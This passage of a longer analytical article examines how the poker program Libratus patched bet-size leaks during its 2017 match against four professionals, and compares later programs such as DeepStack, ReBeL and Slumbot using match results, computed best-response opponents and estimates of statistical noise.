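For the two sizes that came from gaps, the solver also gave the opponent at least one ordinary bet size that was already in the blueprint, which Brown and Sandholm call a default sibling bet. Without it, the new size would be the only raise in the solver's model, so every good hand would raise to 273, when a real player might raise to 250 with some of them. With the sibling bet included, the solver worked out which hands a sensible player would raise to each size and prepared a response to that mixture. It used a coarser abstraction for play after the sibling bet and then discarded that part of the solution, since the blueprint already covered it.

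Libratus used these responses against any player who bet the new size or a similar one. By the end of the match, it was playing about half its hands with a strategy from this form of the self-improver.

For the day's most common size, the solver left out the sibling bet. At the opening, for example, the opponent could only fold or raise to that one size. The resulting strategy responds well to someone who always raises to the same amount, but someone who mixes sizes could exploit it. Libratus therefore used it only if a player had chosen exactly that size the last eight times they bet in the same situation. The players changed their sizes almost every day, so this rarely happened, and this version had little effect on the match.

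New responses to an opening raise had a theoretical limit on their exploitability if the solver included a sibling bet. No action comes before the opening raise, so the solver did not have to assume anything about how the opponent had played. For three-bets, which follow other actions, the self-improver used unsafe solving. This method had no such guarantee, but it had usually produced low exploitability in tests on smaller games.

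### What could trigger a repair

After the match, Sandholm described the self-improver as if it measured how much each leak had cost. Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, quotes him as saying that the program could detect which holes were the biggest and which the players had exploited most often. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* also quotes him as saying that an algorithm analysed the holes that the players had "identified and exploited". But the scoring rule uses only how often the players chose a bet size and how far that size was from a known one, not wins or losses.

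In the invented example, suppose Libratus lost an average of 40 chips each time a player raised to 225 and 5 chips each time a player raised to 350. It would have lost 8,000 chips that day to the smaller raise and 2,000 to the larger one. The self-improver would still have worked on the larger raise rather than the smaller one.

Measuring the losses would have been difficult, though. A few large pots can outweigh a difference of 40 chips over 200 hands, so ranking bet sizes by results would often have picked out sizes against which Libratus had just been unlucky. The total loss from a leak is the number of times opponents use it multiplied by the average loss each time. The module could count the first exactly, and it used the bet's distance from the nearest planned size as a rough stand-in for the second. To win a lot from a badly rounded bet, the players generally had to use it often, which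 made a repair more likely. They could have tried to divert repairs to other odd bet sizes by using those even more often, but the hands they did this with would have counted towards their results.

The module also needed no information about the players' cards. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, said that Libratus never looked at them, even when the players had shown them. It did not assess whether a particular player folded or bluffed too much. It responded to individual habits in a limited way, through the rule about eight bets in a row, and it chose among several blueprints according to its position and how the players had been opening. But most of what the self-improver added was, in Sandholm's word, "universal", meaning it would help against any opponent who used similar bets.

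Only an unfamiliar bet size could trigger a repair. If Libratus called too often against an ordinary pot-sized raise, the players could have used that raise in every hand without increasing any gap's score. The same is true of errors in its estimates of a hand's value on the turn, or in its assumptions about which hands an opponent would have there. An odd size that the players tried only a few times would also have scored too low for a repair, however much they won with it.

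Nobody had calculated how large the remaining leaks were. Brown guessed in the interview with Pempus that a perfect equilibrium strategy might beat Libratus by about 150 mbb/hand, but said the figure could be anywhere between 50 and 500. A best response to Libratus would win at least as much as the equilibrium strategy.

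## What the professionals tried against Libratus in 2017

Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou played Libratus at the Rivers Casino from 11 to 30 January 2017. They lost 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands, or 147 mbb/hand. In the first week they found a real leak in how the program answered certain opening raises, and they nearly drew level. They then spent a day attacking another leak that probably never existed, and never got close again. Carnegie Mellon University announced afterwards that the players had taught Libratus about its weaknesses. This is partly true, but there is little evidence that the repairs made to Libratus overnight decided the match.

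### What each side expected

Bookmakers made the players favourites by 4 or 5 to 1, according to Fortune (2017). Brown told Pempus that Libratus had beaten Claudico by 100 to 120 mbb/hand in tests, a little more than the 92 the professionals had won from Claudico in 2015, so he and his fellow developer Sandholm thought they had a small edge.

Brown later decided that this comparison had made the players look too strong. They had won part of their 92 mbb/hand by exploiting Claudico's leaks, while Libratus had won its whole margin without trying to exploit anything. If leaks accounted for half of the players' margin, their advantage over Claudico in ordinary play would have been 46 mbb/hand, less than half of Libratus's margin.

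Les and Kim had been on the team that beat Claudico in 2015, and the players planned to win the same way, by finding weak spots and attacking them repeatedly. But most of the earlier tactics no longer worked. On the turn and river, Libratus used the real pot size and took card removal into account. The main weakness its developers knew about was that it rounded unusual bets in the first two rounds.

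### The conditions of the match

The developers set conditions that favoured the players, so that a win for the program would be hard to dispute. Every evening the players received a record of the day's hands that included the cards Libratus had folded, which professionals almost never see. The players could study the records with any software and bring in outside help. They did both, and spent hours a day on the analysis.

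The professionals could also coordinate, as long as they did not discuss a hand in progress. Chou told Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, that he and the others shared notes and tips every day. They divided up the search, with different players trying different bet sizes. The developers gave them programmable keys for betting unusual fractions of the pot.

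Other rules reduced the effect of luck. As in 2015, the organisers mirrored the cards within two pairs of players. When someone went all-in before the river, both sides received their average share of the pot over all the cards that could still come. A player with a 75% chance of winning a pot of 40,000 chips therefore got 30,000. These rules made the nightly records a better guide to who had played well.

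The players could take as long as they wanted over a decision, and if they said they had clicked the wrong button, the developers cancelled the hand. Libratus ignored how long the players took to act, but the players could look for patterns in its timing. The developers had anticipated this and made sure that Libratus's speed did not depend on its cards.

But the players lacked the heads-up display they relied on at home, a program that online professionals use to see running statistics on an opponent during play, such as how often the opponent folds to a raise. McAulay told Engadget in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* that without those numbers, "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not". When the players suspected during a session that Libratus had started folding less, they agreed to carry on and check the data later, which he said had cost them a lot of money.

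The schedule was hard on the players too, although they had chosen it. They could have spread the hands over more days or taken days off, but they played 20 days in a row, which gave the program the fewest nights for repairs. Each had to play about 1,500 hands a day. McAulay, Les and Kim each spent an average of more than 20 seconds thinking per hand, or over eight hours a day, before the evening's analysis.

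The players in the casino match would split $200,000 whether or not they beat Libratus. Brown and Sandholm report that each player was guaranteed $20,000 and that the other $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished above the lowest scorer. As in 2015, a player who shared a good idea could lose money by helping a teammate finish higher. The players still cooperated heavily, which suggests that they cared more about beating the program than about their individual winnings.

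### The first six days

Libratus won on each of the first three days, Engadget reports. The players narrowed the gap on day four, and good results on day six brought them within 50,000 chips. Les said that by then they were "feeling really confident".

Brown told Pempus that the professionals noticed during the first week that Libratus responded badly to particular sizes of opening raise, and that they were right. The cause was the way the program rounded bet sizes, which mattered more than the developers had expected.

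This is the best-supported discovery of the match, because someone who knew how the program worked confirmed both the leak and its cause. The players did not have to search the whole game for the leak, since two of them had already seen Claudico mishandle unusual bets. The leak was also in the first decision of a hand, which they could repeat thousands of times. Nobody has published how many chips they won with it.

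Other parts of Libratus's play were much harder to study. Kim said in the players' Reddit question-and-answer session that human players usually use one or two bet sizes, while Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15 (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*). Sandholm told Engadget that its bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot. Libratus also made donk bets, which are bets into an opponent who took the lead in the previous round. Poker books advise against them.

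Using so many bet sizes leaves an observer with fewer examples of each. If an opponent bets 1,500 times in some situation and uses two sizes equally often, the observer sees 750 examples of each. With 15 sizes, the observer sees only 100 of each and must judge from those hands whether the opponent bluffs too often at that size.

The players changed their bet sizes almost every day so that Libratus could not prepare for them with its overnight repairs. This created a similar problem, because they had to use a new size many times to learn whether it worked, and heavy use made the program more likely to add a response to it.

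### The plan to three-bet every hand

On the night after the sixth day, the players reviewed the data as usual and settled on what Kim called a "crazy strategy we would never do online". Whenever Libratus opened with a raise, they would three-bet, or reraise before the flop, with any cards and always to the same size. Les told Engadget that they had reason to believe this size would work well against the program. Brown told Pempus that they three-bet 80% of their hands, rather than all of them, for a day because Libratus had looked weak against that size in their data.

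Neither Les nor Brown explained what the weakness was supposed to be. Reraising with even the worst hands makes most sense if the opponent folds too often. Suppose Libratus raises to 250 chips and the player in the big blind, who has already put in 100, reraises to 1,000. He is risking 900 more chips to win the 350 in the pot. Even if he loses the 900 every time Libratus continues, he makes money as long as it folds more than 72% of the time, because

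900 / (900 + 350) = 0.72.

If Libratus folded 80% of the time, every reraise would earn the player an average of 100 chips, whatever cards he held. If it folded only half the time, he would lose up to 275 chips on average, though the loss would be smaller in practice because he would win some of the hands that continued. But he would often play a large pot with a bad hand, and he would have to act first on every later round. Many of those pots would also reach the turn, where Libratus was strongest.

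The plan failed on the day they tried it. Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky, but Les said that from then on they went "backwards and backwards". Brown told Pempus that he didn't think the weakness had ever been real. He thought the players had mistaken random variation in the hands played so far for a pattern.

People who search a lot of data for anything unusual can easily mistake luck for a real pattern. If Libratus folded to a certain reraise half the time, and the players made that reraise 200 times, they would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least 115 folds, enough to suggest that it folded too much. But if they checked 50 combinations of bet size and situation this way, the chance that at least one would look this bad by luck alone would be about 64%. The four players had outside helpers and analysis software to look for such patterns, so they were likely to find some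 false ones along with the real ones.

Brown's explanation is plausible but unproven, since he gave it as his opinion without citing a calculation. Libratus may have had a small weakness against that reraise size, worth attacking with some hands but not with nearly all of them. If the players had used the size often earlier in the week, the program might also have added a response to it before day seven. But their heavy use of the reraise on day seven could not have caused a repair the night before.

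Engadget nevertheless cites the constant three-bets as an attack that brought no lasting success because Libratus was repairing itself in the background. Such repairs might explain why a plan would stop working after a day or two, but not why this one went wrong from the start.

The players' experiments could also lose them chips. If a reraise with a bad hand did not exploit a real leak, it was a losing play, even though Libratus was not designed to exploit its opponents' mistakes.

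### How the loss grew

According to Spice and Allen, the players were 459,154 chips behind after nine days and 49,240 hands. They lost about 93 mbb/hand over that period and about 185 mbb/hand over the remaining 70,760 hands. The table combines the nine-day score with the final result and the scores from Engadget. The day 14 score is approximate because Engadget reported only that Libratus was 750,000 ahead as the match entered its third week.

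| Days | Deficit at the end | Chips lost in this period | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | about 50,000 | about 50,000 | about 8,000 |
| 7–9 | 459,154 | about 410,000 | about 136,000 |
| 10–14 | about 750,000 | about 290,000 | about 58,000 |
| 15–20 | 1,766,250 | about 1,016,000 | about 169,000 |

More than half of the loss came in the last six days, when the players were worn out. On the evening before the match ended, Kim said he had played very badly the previous day and had made big mistakes out of frustration. By then the players had little hope of catching up and planned to rush through the remaining hands.

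All four players finished behind Libratus. The table gives each player's result and the prize money calculated from the formula. *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017) reports payments of about $75,000 for first place and about $20,000 for last, which agree with the calculated amounts.

| Player | Chips | mbb/hand | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | −85,649 | −29 | $74,348 |
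| McAulay | −277,657 | −93 | $61,213 |
| Chou | −522,857 | −174 | $44,439 |
| Les | −880,087 | −293 | $20,000 |
| All four | −1,766,250 | −147 | $200,000 |

These results are a poor way to rank the players, because the mirrored cards balanced out only within each pair. The combined result is much more reliable. Brown and Sandholm give it a statistical significance of 99.98%, assuming the hands were independent. They call this assumption "not entirely inappropriate", because both sides adapted during the match. They offer the figure as a rough guide to the role of luck.

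The professionals lost about 1.6 times as much per hand to Libratus as Claudico had lost to its human opponents. Doug Polk, who had played against Claudico, said they lost at about 2.5 times Claudico's rate, and The Christian Science Monitor repeats this. That figure is roughly right only for total chips lost, because the Libratus match was 50% longer.

### What the players thought was happening

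As the losses mounted, some players suspected that Libratus was playing completely differently against each of them, and others that it was adapting to their styles during play, Engadget reports. Another theory was that the developers were adjusting the program by hand between sessions.

Brown denied all of this. He told Pempus that nobody had instructed Libratus to fold or reraise more often, and that the four players had faced the same program throughout. He said the only tuning was the automatic work on unfamiliar bet sizes. Sandholm likewise told Engadget that the program wasn't looking for ways to attack the players and was only strengthening its own defences.

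The players were partly right that Libratus was adapting to them. It chose among several blueprints based partly on how its opponents had been opening. It also changed its own bet sizes at random, which could easily have looked like adaptation to someone watching without live statistics.

Libratus's self-improver did not measure whether the program was winning or losing against a given bet size. Some press accounts made the program sound more responsive than it was. Communications of the ACM, for example, reported that Libratus constantly evaluated how well its strategies were working and changed the unproductive ones.

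Chou gave the best-known explanation. "Every time we find a weakness, it learns from us," he told Spice and Allen after nine days, and said the weakness would be gone by the next day. Kim was less certain when the players met Sandholm and Brown the day after the match. He told them that each hole the team found had either been patched by the next day or had never existed, Aupperlee reports.

Kim's two explanations would have been hard for the players to tell apart. If Libratus fixed a real leak overnight, the players' trick would stop working the next morning, but it would probably also stop working if the leak had only been a run of good luck, because the luck was unlikely to continue. In either case, the players would naturally have credited the program with fixing a weakness, since they knew that it changed every night.

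The repairs were also too limited to explain every weakness that disappeared. Aupperlee reported that the supercomputer worked on only three bet sizes a night and one more during the day, and that Sandholm said big holes sometimes took more than a day to fix. Only unfamiliar bet sizes before the flop triggered repairs, so if a weakness against an ordinary raise seemed to vanish overnight, the self-improver could not have been the cause.

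### Did the repairs decide the match?

According to Brown, the players found a real leak in Libratus's responses to opening raises during the first week and almost wiped out its lead. He told Pempus that the program then filled those gaps overnight, and that this was why the match turned. By the end, Libratus was playing about half its hands with strategies that its self-improver module had added.

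Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus used the humans' ability to find potential weaknesses. In that sense, the players did teach the program, but it took only a list of bet sizes from them and calculated the responses without copying how they played.

The timing does not fit very well with the claim that the repairs decided the match. Libratus was already ahead on the first day, before it had made any repairs. The players' best spell came on days four to six, after several nights of repairs. After a run of disastrous days, their losses slowed between days 10 and 14, even though Libratus had made more repairs by then. Luck could explain such short swings, but it could equally explain part of the turnaround after day six.

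Several other changes at around the same time could have increased the losses even if Libratus had made no repairs. The players lost a day to the three-bet plan and became tired and discouraged. Spice and Allen report that by day nine the supercomputing centre had assigned more of its machines to the match than at the start. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Sandholm as saying that the players became more aggressive early in hands to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus had the advantage.

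In the same interview, Brown gave other reasons for the result. He said that Libratus's recalculation after every bet on the turn and river and its balanced use of very large bets were both key to its success. He also said that it won because it had no vulnerabilities the players could exploit. This is hard to reconcile with the "fairly substantial hole" in its responses to opening raises, unless he meant that the players couldn't exploit anything for long.

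The early scores suggest that the repairs may have mattered more for the size of the win than for who won. If the players had kept losing at the average rate of the first six days, they would have finished roughly 180,000 chips behind, a margin small enough for luck to have reversed. But this average includes the first three days, when they were still looking for weaknesses. If they could have kept using the opening raises that worked on their better days, they might have come out ahead.

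The developers did not compare the repaired Libratus with an unrepaired version, so nobody knows how the four players would have done against one. Each player faced two copies of the program at the same time, and the developers could have repaired one copy and left the other as it was on the first day. The players would have been equally tired against both, so a large difference in results would have suggested that the repairs caused it.

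## Later heads-up programs tested by people and by computed opponents

Between 2016 and 2020, people also played the heads-up no-limit programs DeepStack, Lengpudashi and ReBeL, and lost overall to each of them. But each player had far less time to look for leaks than in the Libratus match. Local best response, the computed opponent that looks one action ahead, could not beat DeepStack or ReBeL either, though it can miss real leaks. The clearest evidence of leaks is that Slumbot, whose developer gave researchers its strategy, lost about 1,800 mbb/hand to a newer computed opponent.

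| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Average hands per player | Program's winnings (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 1,359 | 486 |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 30,000 | 147 |
| Lengpudashi, April 2017 | 6 Chinese players | 36,000 | 6,000 | 220 |
| ReBeL, 2020 | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 7,500 | 165 |

### How DeepStack avoided rounding bets

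DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, computed a new strategy every time it had to act, starting with the first decision of the hand, rather than relying on a blueprint. It always used the actual pot size, so it never had to round an opponent's bet, whereas Libratus still did before the turn.

Solving the whole hand from the first bet would have taken far too long. Before the turn, DeepStack looked ahead only to the end of the betting round and used a neural network to estimate how many chips each possible hand would win after that. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations on the turn and another on 1 million on the flop. Each network's inputs were the pot, the public cards and how likely each player was to hold each hand. These likelihoods mattered because a hand is worth more against weak hands than against strong ones.

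Between decisions, DeepStack kept two lists: the probability of each hand it might hold, and a limit on how much the opponent should be able to earn with each possible hand, much like the fixed payoffs in Libratus's solver. Neither list had to change when the opponent bet, so DeepStack didn't have to estimate which hands the opponent would bet that amount with.

Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on how exploitable this method can be. If the network's estimates are wrong by less than *ε* and the solver runs for *T* rounds of calculation, then

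exploitability < *k*₁*ε* + *k*₂/√*T*,

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and more calculation therefore bring the strategy closer to an equilibrium. But the proof assumes that the solver considers every legal bet. To act within five seconds, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, so the guarantee did not cover the program that people played. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), the paper on ReBeL, adds that all earlier programs of this kind, including DeepStack, relied at least partly on unsafe solving.

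### DeepStack against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 players from 17 countries. According to *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, the researchers accepted only people who described themselves as professional poker players when they registered. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, at up to four tables at once. The three best players among those who finished won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players completed all their hands, one of them after the deadline.

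DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220. The researchers corrected for luck in the deals and in DeepStack's random choices, which gave 486 with a margin of 40. Without the correction, that precision would have required about 30 times as many hands.

The correction reversed some individual results. Martin Sturc finished 515 mbb/hand ahead of DeepStack, but the corrected estimate was a loss of 70, with a margin of error of 119. He did best of the eleven players who finished, and only his corrected loss was small enough that it could have been luck. Phil Laak, whose team beat Polaris in 2007, had a corrected loss of 212.

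Critics of the match question the quality of DeepStack's opponents. Moravčík and colleagues themselves described Libratus's opponents as heads-up specialists, but their own only as professional poker players. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* that many of DeepStack's opponents had played a strategy far from sound by the standards of strong programs and professionals. One co-author, Noam Brown, had helped build Libratus and so was not a neutral judge.

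The results support the criticism, though. The 22 players who stopped early lost an average of about 740 mbb/hand, roughly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of the eleven who finished lost more than 1,000 mbb/hand.

DeepStack also did well against the stronger players. It beat ten of the eleven finishers by a statistically significant margin. The six who did best lost an average of 154 mbb/hand, about the same as the specialists lost to Libratus. Choosing these six by their results makes them look stronger than they were, but the comparison still suggests that DeepStack was not just profiting from very weak opponents.

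In the January 2017 version of their paper, Moravčík and colleagues called DeepStack the first program to beat professionals at the game. In the version published in March, they said only that it beat professionals with statistical significance. Schmid (2021), one of the paper's two lead authors, repeated the claim that DeepStack was first in his doctoral thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. The dates support this, since DeepStack's matches ended a month before the Libratus match began, but Libratus was the first of the two to beat a team of heads-up specialists.

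The match was a weak search for leaks, however good the players were. Even those who finished played only a tenth as many hands as each of Libratus's opponents, and the prizes were small.

### Why losing to DeepStack does not clear it of leaks

Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings that the researchers reported, by between 383 and 775 mbb/hand. It lost 383 in the setting where it had won 4,020 against the 2016 version of Slumbot. It lost 602 in another setting, where it could choose among 56 bet sizes on the flop but could only fold, check or call on the other rounds. The researchers included this test because DeepStack relied most on its networks on the flop.

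According to *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, these results suggest that finding flaws in DeepStack would take a more sophisticated search than the one that exposed flaws in the competition programs. They don't prove that DeepStack is flawless.

Experiments in a smaller game show why the caution is justified. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, tested local best response on strategies for Leduc hold'em, the six-card game. They trained the strategies for only a few rounds of self-play so that some mistakes would remain. After 34 rounds, local best response could no longer win anything, and it did even worse against strategies with more training. An exact best response would still have profited from any remaining mistakes. Lisý had helped create both local best response and DeepStack.

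Zarick and colleagues found another reason for doubt when they built their own version of DeepStack. Local best response, limited to folding, checking or calling, lost 536 mbb/hand to this copy, more than the 428 it had lost to the original. Yet the copy lost 63 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands to Slumbot, which looks up its play in a stored strategy and computes nothing during a hand.

Zarick and colleagues call this a considerable loss, but the 95% margin of error is about 78 mbb/hand, so luck could explain it. Even at the favourable end of that range, the copy would have won only about 15 mbb/hand against a type of program with very large leaks. DeepStack itself might have done better or worse. The copy handled the river differently, and the researchers checked its resemblance to DeepStack by comparing the two programs' first decisions in a hand.

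They then improved the method in a new program, Supremus, which considered more bet sizes, ran more rounds of calculation and used more accurate networks. It beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands, with a margin of error of about 86. Local best response lost 951 mbb/hand to Supremus, but again it could only fold, check or call. That restriction had reduced its winnings against the 2016 Slumbot to 522, about an eighth of its best result, so the test is weak evidence about what leaks Supremus has.

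### The match in Hainan

Lengpudashi, whose name means "cold poker master", was a version of Libratus. It played six Chinese players in Hainan from 6 to 10 April 2017. Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players*, reports that the program won 792,327 chips over 36,000 hands, or 220 mbb/hand. The winning side received a prize of about $290,000. All six players lost, according to Caixin's *China's Star Poker Players Fold Against Smart Machine* (2017).

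The team took a different approach from the Pittsburgh professionals. *AI machine thrashes top poker players* (2017), a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, says the team included engineers, computer scientists and investors, who tried to use their knowledge of game theory and machine intelligence against the program. The report gives no example of a tactic they tried or a leak they thought they had found. Xu Chaojun, one of the players, told Caixin that the hardest part had been controlling his emotions.

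The team's leader, Alan Du, had won a World Series of Poker title in 2016, but Spice describes him as an amateur and a venture capitalist. He and his teammates played an average of 6,000 hands each over five days. Technical knowledge might help a team guess where a program has leaks, but this match was a poor test of that idea because the players had little time and may have been weaker at heads-up poker than Libratus's opponents.

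Carnegie Mellon pointed out that Lengpudashi's winning margin was larger than the 147 mbb/hand Libratus had won by in January. If results varied as much per hand as in the Libratus match, the Hainan result has a 95% margin of error of about 140 mbb/hand. The program's lead was probably real, but the difference between the two matches could easily be due to luck or differences in the opponents' strength.

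### ReBeL against Dong Kim

Dong Kim, who had also played against Claudico and Libratus, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL in 2020. He lost 165 mbb/hand after a correction for luck, with a 95% margin of error of about 135.

Like DeepStack, ReBeL combined a limited lookahead with a neural network that estimated what each hand was worth, but it trained the network on situations from self-play instead of random ones. It normally considered at most nine actions at each decision. If an opponent bet a size it hadn't included, it added that bet to the part of the game it was solving. It averaged less than two seconds per hand.

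ReBeL was probably better than Kim, but the result doesn't show that it was a harder opponent for him than Libratus. Kim had lost only 29 mbb/hand to Libratus, with an estimated margin of error of about 150, so luck could easily explain the difference between his two results. He also played only a quarter as many hands against ReBeL, so he had less chance to notice a pattern and test it.

ReBeL's developers also ran local best response against it with no bets until the turn, a setting that had been effective against Slumbot in 2016. Local best response lost 881 mbb/hand.

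ReBeL's developers measured its exploitability directly in a smaller game, where both players automatically check or call until the turn and the first four public cards are always the same. Its strategy was about as exploitable as one produced by 125 rounds of ordinary self-play on the whole smaller game. Leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 rounds, so ReBeL's strategy was respectable but still had leaks.

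The paper's table of results has no entry for local best response against Libratus. Brown's guess of 50 to 500 mbb/hand can't substitute for the missing result, because it was for an equilibrium opponent, and a best response could win much more.

ReBeL's developers decided not to release its poker code, partly because people could use it to cheat. That decision also stops outside researchers from using computed opponents to look for leaks in the program.

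### Opponents that learn where the leaks are

Local best response chooses its actions by a fixed rule, which assumes that nobody will bet again. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the rule with one that a program learns by trial and error. The strategy they want to test never changes, so the learning program can treat it as part of the rules of the game, like the deck. The best way to play that one-player game is a best response. For each decision in a hand, the program works as follows:

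1. It calculates how likely its opponent is to hold each hand, just as local best response does, and picks one of those hands at random.
2. It plays the rest of the hand in simulation, using the opponent's real strategy for the opponent's actions and trying out different actions of its own.
3. When the simulation reaches a situation it has not explored yet, a neural network estimates how much the hand will win.
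4. It repeats this many times, and the simulations gradually concentrate on the actions that do best.
5. It takes an action based on how often the simulations chose each one.

The network then learns from the results, so its estimates improve over many hands. The training takes a lot of computing power. Each experiment used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

Timbers and colleagues first tried the method on very simple strategies. One ignored its cards and called or raised with equal probability. The learned opponent won 47,900 mbb/hand from it, while the best published result for local best response was 24,400. Local best response won less because its fixed rule assumes that the strategy won't keep raising. Against a strategy that always calls, that assumption is correct, and the two methods won almost the same amount, 49,700 and 49,000.

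The method can also indicate how hard a leak is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc strategies with almost identical exploitability, one that folded every hand and one that came from seven rounds of self-play. The learned opponent had more trouble exploiting the self-play strategy. A person, too, would surely notice within minutes that the other strategy always folds, so a program's exploitability alone cannot show whether people are likely to find its leaks.

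How much the method finds also depends on its training. In the board game Go, it won about 20% of its games against one version of the strong program AlphaZero and 40% against another. After the researchers trained it in stages against gradually stronger opponents, it won around 90%. A low figure from a learned opponent may therefore just mean that the opponent needed better training.

### What opponents have won from Slumbot

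Slumbot won the 2018 computer competition, and anyone can play against it. Its developer, Eric Jackson, helped Timbers and colleagues reproduce the 2016 version. The learned opponent beat this reproduction by 1,259 mbb/hand using only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in.

It seemed to find leaks that local best response missed only when compared with the version that Lisý and Bowling let bet on every round, which won 763. Local best response won 4,020 when they made it wait until the turn to bet. Timbers and colleagues concluded that this kind of tuning by people who know poker was important.

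Milec and colleagues later found that the two results were not comparable. Jackson confirmed that he had given Timbers and colleagues a newer strategy than the one Lisý and Bowling had tested. Milec and colleagues obtained the same newer strategy and ran local best response against it. Waiting until the turn no longer helped, but with the four actions available on every round, local best response won 1,388 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 150. This is at least as much as the learned opponent had won, so there is no evidence that learning found more of Slumbot's leaks.

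They did better with their own method, continual depth-limited best response. It looks several actions ahead, using the program's known strategy for that part of the hand, and assumes that both players will play well afterwards. It won 1,774 mbb/hand from Slumbot, almost 400 more than local best response. It can also respond to a new opponent immediately, whereas the learned method needs separate training for each one.

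The table combines these results with those of programs that played Slumbot without knowing its strategy. Modicum was an earlier program that solved a few moves ahead. The results may not all be against the same version of Slumbot.

| Opponent | Knows Slumbot's strategy | Won from Slumbot (mbb/hand) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of DeepStack | no | −63 | 78 |
| Modicum | no | 11 | 10 |
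| ReBeL | no | 45 | 10 |
| Supremus | no | 176 | 86 |
| Learned best response | yes | 1,259 | not reported |
| Local best response | yes | 1,388 | 150 |
| Depth-limited best response | yes | 1,774 | 137 |

Even Supremus, which was not designed to exploit mistakes, won only about a tenth as much as the best computed opponent. The true gap could be wider, because all three computed opponents used just four actions, and an exact best response might win much more than 1,774.

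None of these papers reports how human visitors have done against Slumbot, and the computed results show little about its mistakes in poker terms. The figure of 1,774 mbb/hand is a total that doesn't identify particular mistakes, whereas Doug Polk could point to a specific error with the size of the pot after the Claudico match. Timbers and colleagues suggest using a learned opponent to pick out the hands a program plays badly, for its developers to investigate.

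### From matches to commercial tools

Card Player's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) describes how professionals analyse hands with solvers, which calculate near-equilibrium strategies for a given situation. GTO Wizard AI, released in 2023, lets them choose the stack sizes and the hands each player might hold. The article gives no match results or exploitability figure for GTO Wizard AI, so the program can't be ranked against Supremus or ReBeL.

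Some people use such tools to cheat at online poker, either by consulting a solver during a hand or by letting a program play for them. Several well-known professionals have been banned for using outside help. Poker sites compare players' solver queries with the hands they played, and look for bet sizes too consistent and reactions too fast for a human. Sites can use these signs to detect a program even if it has no leak that an opponent could exploit.

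According to the article, automated players follow near-perfect strategies, but it gives no measurements to support this. A video that resurfaced in January 2026 appeared to show more than 20 computers running accounts on major poker sites and sharing their private cards. An opponent could lose to such a group even if each program's strategy had large leaks, because each program would have information about cards that an honest player couldn't see.

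## How many hands it takes to find a leak

Poker results are too noisy to reveal most leaks within a single match. In the 2015 and 2017 matches, a full day's play by all four professionals was enough to estimate their win rate only to within about 350 mbb/hand. Players can learn much sooner how often a program folds, and a computed opponent with access to the program's strategy can look that up.

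### How much results vary from hand to hand

The published results are enough to estimate the noise. The standard deviation measures how much the results of single hands vary around the average. Dividing it by √*n* gives the standard error, the typical error in an average over *n* hands.

Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 for Libratus's win, so luck would produce a margin this large in only 2 of 10,000 matches between equal sides. A margin that unlikely is about 3.72 standard errors. One standard error is therefore 147 / 3.72 = 39.5 mbb/hand, and the standard deviation is

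39.5 × √120,000 ≈ 13,700 mbb,

or about 14 big blinds per hand.

The Claudico match gives a similar standard deviation, between 13 and 16 big blinds per hand. This follows from Ganzfried's report that the professionals' margin was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level, which places it between 1.645 and 1.96 standard errors. DeepStack's matches were noisier, at about 24 big blinds per hand, judging by their uncorrected margin of error. The mirrored deals and the rule for sharing all-in pots probably made Libratus's match less noisy, but differences in playing style could also have mattered.

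With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds, a day of 6,000 hands has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × 14,000 / √6,000 ≈ 354 mbb/hand.

The table shows how many hands it takes for the margin of error to shrink to the size of a player's true advantage. Even then, the player has only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result.

| True advantage (mbb/hand) | Hands | Time for four players at 6,000 hands a day |
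|---|---|---|
| 50 (a good professional's target) | 301,000 | 50 days |
| 92 (the professionals against Claudico) | 89,000 | 15 days |
| 147 (Libratus against the professionals) | 35,000 | 6 days |
| 500 | 3,000 | half a day |
| 1,774 (the best computed opponent against Slumbot) | 240 | under half an hour |

Noise can hide a small advantage for weeks, but not a huge one. If the professionals had found a way to win 1,774 mbb/hand, they would have noticed the same day. Their results show that they did not use such a counter-strategy for long, but one may still have existed.

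These calculations assume that the hands were independent and that both sides played the same way throughout, and neither assumption quite held. Mirrored deals tend to offset each other, so treating them as unrelated may slightly overstate the noise. The players also grew tired and Libratus was updated overnight, so the 147 mbb/hand is an average over several versions of the program and over fresh and exhausted opponents.

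### Did Libratus get better during the match?

Jimmy Chou thought so. "The bot gets better and better every day," he told Spice and Allen after nine days. Libratus won about 93 mbb/hand over the first 49,240 hands and about 185 over the remaining 70,760. The difference is about 92 mbb/hand, with a standard error of

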